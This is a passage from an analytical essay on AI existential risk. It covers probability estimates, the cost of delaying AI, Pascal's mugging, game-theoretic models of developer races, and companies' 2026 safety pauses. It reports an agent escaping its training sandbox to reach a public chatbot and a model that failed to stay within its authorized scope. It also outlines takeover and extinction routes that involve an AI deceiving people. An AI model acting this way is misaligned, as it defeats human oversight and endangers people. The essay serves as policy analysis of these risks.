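Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%, though in 2022 he revised it to more than 10%. Raising only the third step to 60% and the fifth to 55% is enough to give nearly 11%. Someone a little more sceptical at every step, with 50%, 70%, 25%, 50%, 25% and 90%, would get 1%. The reviewers of his report had all read the same argument, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to above 50%.

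The method is useful mainly because it shows people where they disagree. If a reader accepts every step except the fifth, the remaining argument is about whether people would manage to correct the systems in time. Pinker and Alexander might have made more progress this way than by arguing about the nature of intelligence.

But the method also makes two mistakes easy. One is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and multiplying gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Carlsmith formally avoids this mistake by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but it is hard to fully imagine having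 been wrong three times already and then estimate the fourth step afresh.

The other mistake is to treat the result as the whole risk. Carlsmith's steps leave out, for example, a terrorist who uses AI to design a plague and an AI-assisted crisis that ends in nuclear war, so 5% is too low as an estimate of all existential risk from AI. It may be too high for extinction alone, because his final step includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

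Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, used a chain of steps to argue that the probability of extinction is low. Like Pinker, they stress that AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity. They also argue that robots are developing slowly, and that people could step in at each stage of automating mines, factories and shipping. This is a good reason to expect warning before an AI system could survive without us, but a weaker reason to expect that we would survive. It assumes that people would step in, even though companies with profitable automated factories would have a strong incentive to build more.

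### Could AI kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI system could use nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate to kill every human.

Human extinction appears to be very hard to cause. Even using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A pathogen could kill most people, but something would then have to find the isolated communities it had missed. Causing extinction through climate change would require making huge quantities of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which people would have a good chance of noticing. An AI system would also need to have extinction as an objective, control physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and deceive people while it prepared.

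Still, as Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column acknowledges, the team concluded that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". It had looked for a route to extinction that was certain to work or certain to fail, and found neither. The study gives no probability, and it can't exclude methods that nobody has thought of. But it does show that killing everyone would take an enormous amount of work, which the claim "a superintelligence would kill everyone" leaves out. It also shows that disempowerment may account for most of any estimate that combines it with extinction.

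### What the numbers rest on

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a fuller version of Vermeer's complaint that such estimates are really "prophecies". They point out that a probability can come from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, as when an insurer prices fire cover using the record of past house fires. It can also come from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the known population of asteroids and the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

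Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can check the claim that some forecasters are good at judging very unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That outcome has about a 37% chance if the forecasts were right, and about a 90% chance if the true probability of each disaster was 0.1%. The record would therefore barely distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who exaggerated tenfold.

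Pinker makes this complaint by joking that, on Alexander's estimate, extinction by AI is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The joke works because the odds on Rubio reflect polls, earlier primaries and traders with money at stake, while no market could price extinction properly, since no one would survive to collect on a bet. But Alexander gives a range from one in five to one in three, so he isn't claiming much precision.

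Even some who give numbers concede much of this. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" in the same interview where he called 10% not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts for their estimates. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and another group said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

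That last answer is the most modest, but a government can't act on it directly. As AI Impacts argues, policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anybody writes the guesses down. Suppose a safety rule would do as much harm as the loss of 10,000 lives and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion of us. The rule is worth having if the risk is above about one in 80,000. A minister who understands this and rejects the rule because of the harm it would do is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if the minister says nobody can put a number on it.

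The reply has limits. Rejecting the rule commits the minister only to a ceiling on the probability, and many quite different probabilities lie below it. People can also choose without a probability, for instance by preferring policies that do tolerably well whatever happens. Requiring companies to report incidents is useful whether the risk of extinction is 10% or nil, because hacked servers are harmful in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of roughly this sort. But some policies are vital if the danger is large and burdensome if it is small, and choosing between them depends on some view of how large it is.

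Estimates of the risk of extinction this century from a few tenths of a per cent to several per cent are defensible. An estimate near zero would need an argument that rules out the routes to extinction nobody has studied, and RAND didn't find one. An estimate above 50% would need nearly every step in an argument like Carlsmith's to be very likely, and most people who have gone through the steps don't think they are. A 10% risk of either extinction or permanent disempowerment is also defensible, though 10% being the median in a survey isn't a strong reason to believe it.

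### The price of a year's delay

Accepting a probability in this range doesn't imply that AI development should stop, because delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die every year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths.

Here is an illustrative calculation that counts only people alive today. Let *f* be the share of deaths that the technology would prevent each year once it arrived. Delaying it by a year then costs 60 million × *f* lives. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, it saves 8 billion × *d* lives on average. The two are equal when

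*d* = (60 million × *f*) / 8 billion = 0.0075 × *f*

which is 0.75 × *f* percentage points. Cancer causes roughly a sixth of all deaths, so if the technology would cure every cancer and do nothing else, a one-year delay would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.125 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.875%. If it would prevent all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 points.

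Whether a delay could achieve that depends on the size of the risk and how much of it a year of extra safety work would remove. Delay saves lives on balance if the technology would prevent a smaller share of deaths than the share shown in the table below.

| Risk of extinction without delay | If a year removes a tenth of the risk | If a year removes a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 5% of deaths | 0.5% of deaths |
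| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 40% of deaths | 4% of deaths |
| 10% (illustrative) | Any share | 13% of deaths |

How much a pause would reduce the risk matters as much as the size of the risk, but people argue about it far less. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but doubts that a pause would help should be less keen on one than someone who puts the risk at 3% and thinks a year-long pause would be very useful.

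A delay can't remove more risk than exists, which also limits how long it can be worthwhile on this count. If the risk is 3% and the technology would prevent every death, a delay of more than four years would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed all the risk.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation treats all deaths alike, but most people who die in a normal year are old, while extinction would kill children too. Suppose preventing a death gives someone ten more years on average, while the average person would lose forty years in an extinction. Counting years instead of lives then lowers the break-even point from roughly 0.75 × *f* to about 0.19 × *f* percentage points. But if the technology would end ageing, a person who died during the delay might lose centuries, as might everyone killed in an extinction. The break-even point would then return to roughly 0.75 × *f*.

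Counting future generations changes the break-even point much more. About 130 million babies are born each year, so extinction would prevent about 13 billion births over the next century if the rate stayed the same. Counting those people alongside the living lowers the break-even point to about 0.29 × *f*. Nick Bostrom looked much further ahead in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Many people reject this because they don't think failing to bring somebody into existence harms anyone. They can still favour a delay, but they need to show that it would help people alive now.

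Economic losses have the opposite effect. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If a delay cost 5% of that, or $5.5 trillion, and governments valued a life at $2 million, the loss would be equivalent to 2.75 million deaths and would raise the break-even point by about 0.03 percentage points. That is small compared with the effect of leaving cancer uncured for a year, though it would be larger if AI was about to make the economy grow several times faster.

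The extinction risk people should accept for growth alone also depends on how much they value becoming very rich. In one version of the model in the economist Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, they will accept only a much smaller risk. They would accept more if AI also lengthened their lives, because longer life is worth having however rich they already are.

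The effect of a delay is the hardest number to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study, both optimists and pessimists thought slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely, according to Insider.gr. When the institute asked them to assume rapid progress, their estimates of its probability roughly doubled. That is some evidence that pace matters, but it comes from the same kind of judgement as the original numbers. A year's delay would achieve very little if nobody did any safety work during it. A delay by one company might achieve nothing, or make things worse, if a less careful rival took the lead.

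A delay might also lead to fewer deaths than calculated. Stopping work on more powerful general systems needn't stop doctors from using today's models, or biologists from building specialized tools like AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Then *f* should include only the deaths that a more powerful general system would prevent and these tools would not. Nobody knows how many that is, but it is surely fewer than the deaths that AI of any kind could prevent.

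### Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that worrying about extinction by AI is a modern form of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues, who make the comparison at length, object as Howard did that an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They suggest that taking such reasoning seriously would commit us to bombing data centres.

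Philosophers discuss a related puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. In a version that Bostrom published two years later, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost sure that the mugger is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make the deal worthwhile. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Something is clearly wrong when a claim becomes more compelling merely because the person making it has promised more.

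Estimates of several per cent avoid this problem because they matter even without an enormous reward. A 3% chance of losing 8 billion people is an average loss of 240 million lives, without assuming infinite stakes or counting anyone unborn. People buy fire insurance against much smaller chances. Even the lowest of the 2026 estimates, the superforecasters' 0.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, implies an average of at least 800,000 deaths. A measure that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 8,000 lives on average, worth $16 billion at $2 million a life. That would justify a good deal of testing and monitoring, but not bombing data centres, which could start a war and would need to meet the same standard as any other measure.

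Richards and colleagues also observe that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, even though one could wipe us out. But in *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. Modest spending makes sense for a risk that small, particularly now that astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids that come near Earth. A 1% chance of extinction by AI would be ten thousand times greater.

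The charge does hold against some arguments for working on AI risk. Suppose someone asks for a donation that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, and justifies it by the quadrillions of people who might live in the distant future. Both numbers are invented, and the person asking can always raise the second to offset the first. A high overall risk of extinction doesn't strengthen this argument, because the case for donating depends on the tiny chance that this particular donation makes a difference. A 5% risk of extinction is a reason to give only to someone who can explain how the money would lower it.

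## Why might developers who fear a catastrophe still race?

When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected that people would then turn the computers off. Michael Shermer quoted him approvingly in a 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, and added that AI had developed slowly enough to leave time for checks at every stage.

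This is the simplest form of the caution premise, which Pinker also relied on when he dismissed the paperclip machine as something no sophisticated society would build and empower. In a September 2026 editorial, The New York Times gave the premise a political form, arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* objects that this phrase hides how hard it is for a society to recognize a danger, which it must do before it can decide anything, because people struggle to take seriously a catastrophe they can hardly picture.

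According to IT之家, Pinker has since admitted, in his September letter, that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The admission doesn't refute the premise, because releasing a chatbot too early is very different from giving a machine power over everyone. But it weakens his argument, which relied on the good sense of the people these companies employ to build AI.

Schmidt's question also treats "humans" as a single decision-maker, but several competing developers may all notice the danger and still go ahead, even if each of them is sensible.

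### One race, three games

A small model shows how this can happen. Two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or to be cautious. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 0.7. Winning the race is worth 1, losing it to the rival is worth *L*, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If both race, the probability is *q*, and each is equally likely to win. The average payoffs are then:

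- Racing against a cautious rival: 1 − *p*
- Both racing: (1 − *q*)(1 + *L*)/2, because if there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of getting 1 or *L*
- Staying cautious while the rival races: (1 − *p*)*L*

Small changes in the numbers produce three quite different games:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of losing to the rival (*L*) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
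| Risk of catastrophe with one racer (*p*) | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with two racers (*q*) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Payoff if both are cautious | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Payoff for racing against a cautious rival | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Payoff if both race | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Payoff for staying cautious while the rival races | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whether its rival is cautious (a payoff of 0.9 rather than 0.7) or racing (0.48 rather than 0.18). So both developers race and get 0.48 each, although both would have preferred the 0.7 they would get if both were cautious. They race even though they know there is a 20% chance of catastrophe.

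Promises won't help them, because each would gain by breaking its promise. The remedy is to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing. A penalty above 0.2 removes the reason to race against a cautious rival, but a developer that expects its rival to race will still race unless the penalty exceeds 0.3. Somebody also has to detect the racing and impose the penalty, which is much easier for a government supervising two companies than for two governments supervising each other. When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the prospect of losing the other's cooperation can work as a penalty, but not if a single win ends the competition for good.

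The stag hunt changes only the risks. Racing against a cautious rival now yields 0.6, less than the 0.7 from mutual caution, so neither developer wants to race alone. But if the rival races, racing too yields 0.30, while holding back yields only 0.12. Joint caution and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer does better to be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to do the same. The remedy is reassurance, and above all verification, because neither developer would want to race if it were sure the other would be cautious.

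In a game of chicken, losing is tolerable, perhaps because the rival is an ally, but it is extremely dangerous for both developers to race. A developer does best to race if the other will give way (a payoff of 0.8 rather than 0.7) and to give way if the other will race (0.48 rather than 0.32). Each therefore has a reason to look unstoppable, for example by borrowing so much for data centres that it could not survive a delay. If both commit themselves to racing in this way, they face a 60% chance of catastrophe. They need to agree in advance who goes ahead and what the other gets in return. If they can't, and each randomizes its choice so that the other does equally well by racing or giving way, both will race about 15% of the time.

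Which game the developers are playing depends on their beliefs about risk. The first two games differ only in *p* and *q*, and with joint caution worth 0.7, racing alone stops being attractive once *p* exceeds 30%. That threshold falls as the value of joint caution rises. A developer that values joint caution at 0.95, because it expects a careful approach to deliver nearly everything a rushed one would, would prefer to hold back alongside a cautious rival at any *p* above 5%. New evidence of danger can therefore mean that developers who would have raced unless penalized need only trust that their rivals will hold back too.

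### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Real developers can choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

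The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the follower would cut its safety and win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The follower could then win with a level just under 0.2, but letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower would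 gain nothing by overtaking.

More generally, with a lead of *d*, an enmity of *e* and a leader's safety level of *s*, the follower overtakes if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *d*/*e*

so the leader chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. In the example it wins with a 60% chance of causing a disaster. An enmity of 1 would raise this to 80%, and an enmity of 0.2 or less would remove the danger altogether. The leader may be perfectly sincere about safety, but it can afford only as much as its lead allows.

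This also explains why adding teams increases the danger even if no team becomes more reckless. The leader's advantage tends to shrink, which leaves it less room for caution. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the runner-up is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

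The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that information can make things worse. The model gives these average risks for two teams at full enmity:

| Range of possible capabilities | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Teams that learn they are nearly tied cut their safety almost to zero. Teams that learn the gap is wide can be more careful, but safety can't rise above 1, so when large gaps are common, the safety gained in uneven races doesn't make up for the safety lost in close ones. Real companies always know something about their own capability, so the last two columns are the ones that matter in practice. Learning about the rival's capability doesn't change the average risk when capabilities are close together, but doubles it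 when they are spread out.

The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas an inspector would check whether a rival is honouring a promise to slow down. The teams have no such agreement to keep, so the result is not a case against verification. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

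The model suggests two other remedies. Fewer teams would mean larger leads, but would also concentrate power, which worries people like Casper more than a rogue superintelligence does. The teams could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study such an agreement, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

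Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a laboratory game. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. General willingness to take risks did not alone explain these choices. But a laboratory game can't reproduce the fear of killing everybody, and that fear might make real developers more careful than the participants.

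### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

It seems natural that a bad enough catastrophe would eventually scare everyone into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. David Tan, a finance scholar, models two states that are close to deploying an extremely powerful AI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I* and, with probability *π*, gets a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs *each* state *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

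- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so a state that compares them will deploy whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose the chance of success is 80%, the cost 1, the prize 10 and the disaster 100. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 on average, but letting the rival deploy is worth −20, so the state deploys. It will do so for any prize above 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value for that state only if the prize exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper end would rise to 251.25, but the lower end would stay at 1.25.

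A prize of 26.25 is still too small to justify deployment for the two states together. Each state counts only its own loss, while a planner who cared about both states would count both losses and wait for a prize above 51.25. Even a government that fully accounted for the danger to its own citizens would therefore deploy too early.

The cancellation depends on the disaster hitting everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, a player who skips safety steps moves faster and saves money but bears any resulting setback alone, so a larger setback discourages racing. Many ordinary product failures also fall on the company responsible, and companies can learn from them to be careful. An AI takeover, however, would also harm the companies that had held back.

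Tan's argument goes wrong if the rival might really hold back, because he leaves out the case where neither state deploys. In the example, each state gets 0 if neither deploys, −13 if it deploys alone, an expected −16.5 if both rush and are equally likely to get there first, and −20 if it holds back alone. These payoffs make it a stag hunt. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 21% chance that its rival will do so permanently. If the disaster were ten times worse, a 2% chance would be enough, so a bigger disaster does favour restraint as long as the rival might hold back too.

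Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will go ahead. Some races fit that description, but he assumes the rival's determination rather than proving it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also conflicts with his result, since in it a low risk sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out.

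Tan has a better argument about states or companies that trust themselves more than their rivals. If one of them thinks it has an 80% chance of success and its rival only 70%, it will expect deploying first to lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If the size of the disaster, *D*, is 100, deploying first is worth an extra 10 to it, and a larger disaster makes the extra larger. Because of this "saviour premium", as Tan calls it, the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

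Developers who fear a catastrophe may still race because each thinks it would be safer than its rivals, and the history of the leading companies fits this explanation rather well. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby recounts that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Each new company added a competitor to the race its founders were worried about, and at most one of the companies could have been right to think itself the safest.

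Tan doubts that a limited disaster would stop such a race. It might convince everybody that *D*, each side's loss from a global catastrophe, is larger than they had thought. But *D* cancels out, and with a saviour premium a larger *D* makes both sides race faster. He proposes changing the payoffs instead. A state or company could post a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification. Fully correcting the incentive would take a sum of 2*D*, which he accepts nobody could pay. Sharing the prize looks more feasible, but in the example the loser would have to receive about 49% of it. He expects verification to slow the race while both sides are far from the finish, then to speed it up when one side sees that the other is about to win.

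### Preparing for the worst about a rival

A good outcome in the stag hunt depends on trust, which rivals can destroy without meaning to. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety that make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

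AI seems to do badly on the second of these conditions. A government might build a huge data centre to find flaws in its own power grid before hackers do. From abroad, the building looks the same as one meant for attacking other countries' grids or for training a superintelligence. In the stag hunt above, a rival that was 70% confident of joint caution would hold back. If the new data centre reduced its confidence to 60%, racing would become its better choice, and the first government would then have good reason to race as well, even though both wanted only to be safe.

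Racing also makes trust harder to restore. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Secrecy leaves each side guessing what the other is doing, so a government that isn't racing has no easy way to prove it.

A dangerous system might get built even if nobody were competing. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for the world, they will judge the action differently, and it goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea.

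Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each developer able to build it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. A single mistake is enough for the system to be built, so the chance of that happening rises from 10% with one developer to 41% with five and 65% with ten.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* applies the curse to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count overstates the problem, since most of these programmes could not have built a frontier model. Developers also tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and run similar tests. If their mistakes were all identical, ten developers would be no worse than one.

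Faster tests or bigger penalties for racing wouldn't solve this problem, because the mistaken developer doesn't think it is doing anything wrong. A rule that no developer can act on its own judgement alone would help. If three of the five developers had to agree before anyone built the system, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41% to under 1%. But such a rule can also block a safe and useful system. If all five had to agree, one excessively nervous developer could deprive everybody of its benefits, and this would happen more often the more developers there were.

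### Perhaps there is no trap

All these models assume that developers would rather slow down together than race together. But developers may prefer to race because they think the risk is low or the benefits are huge. If *L* is 0.6 in the first model, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% with one racer and 10% with two, joint racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Joint caution is worth only 0.7, so both developers prefer to race. Game theorists call this deadlock. Reassuring each developer that the other would slow down wouldn't help, because neither wants a joint slowdown.

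Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and developers would share those benefits. They would also die in an extinction, so unlike a factory owner who pollutes somebody else's river, they have a personal reason to avoid the harm. Many executives may want little more than market share and profit. Mallaby explains the founders who fear AI without assuming that competition traps them. He thinks they are an exaggerated version of everyone else, excited and scared by technology but willing to accept its risks.

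However, a personal stake isn't enough to make developers choose what is best for everyone. An executive who would die in a catastrophe counts only their own life, or their family's, while eight billion people bear the risk. They may also gain far more than other people from winning. So even in deadlock, where the developers are content to race, the rest of humanity may have good reason to object. The usual answer to such a conflict between developers and everyone else is regulation rather than a treaty among the developers.

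One test of the objection is whether developers want rules that would slow everybody, including themselves. They should welcome such rules if they feel trapped in the race, but not if they are content to be in it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in both the United States and China, and Altman and Musk quickly voiced support. President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*.

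The executives' support is some evidence of a trap, but they gave up little by offering it. GZERO Media points out that slower development would suit companies struggling to finance and build enough data centres. Trump's refusal is just as hard to interpret. He could want joint restraint but not trust China to keep to it, or he could value the lead more than any restraint.

The trap might also be real but of a different kind than people usually describe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to people who think an agreement to stop is hopeless because each side will build superintelligence whatever the other does. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was well above 50%.

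The essay's author sets the value of nobody building at zero. Winning is worth *W*, and doom costs *D*. A country whose rival has paused will want to build only if

(1 − risk) × *W* > risk × *D*

which means that the risk must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to what Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. Above the threshold the race is a stag hunt, and an agreement could last without penalties once each side was sure of the other. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could hold if they think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

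Readers of the essay questioned whether they think that. One pointed out that somebody who expects superintelligence to end ageing may see winning quickly as the difference between dying in a few decades and living more or less forever. From a selfish point of view, doom might not be nine times as bad as dying in a few decades. The author replied that government leaders, at least, don't seem to be considering life extension.

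The threshold between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so the author is right that fear of a Chinese victory can't by itself turn the first into the second. But that fear does mean a developer needs more confidence that its rival will be cautious. In the version at the start of this section, losing was worth 0.2 and caution made sense if the rival was at least 64% likely to be cautious. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, that figure would rise to 71%. The author also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which is why the game of chicken never appears in the essay.

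A more serious difficulty is that the two sides may disagree about the risk. Suppose one developer believes the risks in the stag hunt, 40% if one developer races and 50% if both do, while its rival believes the much lower risks in the prisoner's dilemma. The less worried developer will race whatever happens. The worried one expects this, and it gets 0.30 by racing too but only 0.12 by holding back, so it joins a race that it thinks has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Inspectors would not help, since they would only confirm that the rival was racing. Stopping the race would require either evidence that changed the less worried developer's mind or a penalty large enough to make it hold back anyway.

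## Has caution held among competing AI companies?

The games in the previous section show how sensible developers could race toward a danger they all recognize. In 2026, the companies only partly behaved this way. They dropped promises, but they also paused training, delayed models and asked governments to slow them down.

A company whose model is late for other reasons can claim that it delayed the release out of caution. Restraint is good evidence of caution only if the company gave something up, outsiders could check it, and either rivals matched it or the company kept to it when they didn't. Even restraint that meets these conditions doesn't show that the company was careful enough.

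### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is very close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak, but gets harder to keep as they become dangerous. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

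A decent argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone while less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But that argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which let outsiders see more of what the company is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

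### Stopping after an accident

OpenAI has paused training at least twice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week training pause and tighter security (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and reached a public chatbot. Later that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

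These decisions were probably expensive. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive. Altman also put off a stock market listing, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

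These cases are good evidence for a modest version of the caution premise, in which people notice when something has gone wrong and switch it off. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved, and somebody who fears a takeover worries that the first serious accident could leave nobody able to respond. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on tests before the public had the model.

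Outsiders also had little way to check what OpenAI had stopped, or for how long. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI later complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

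### Calls to slow down

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

Signing required little of the signatories, who asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. The letter could still help if developers are in a stag hunt, where each needs to believe that the others would hold back. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. But Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

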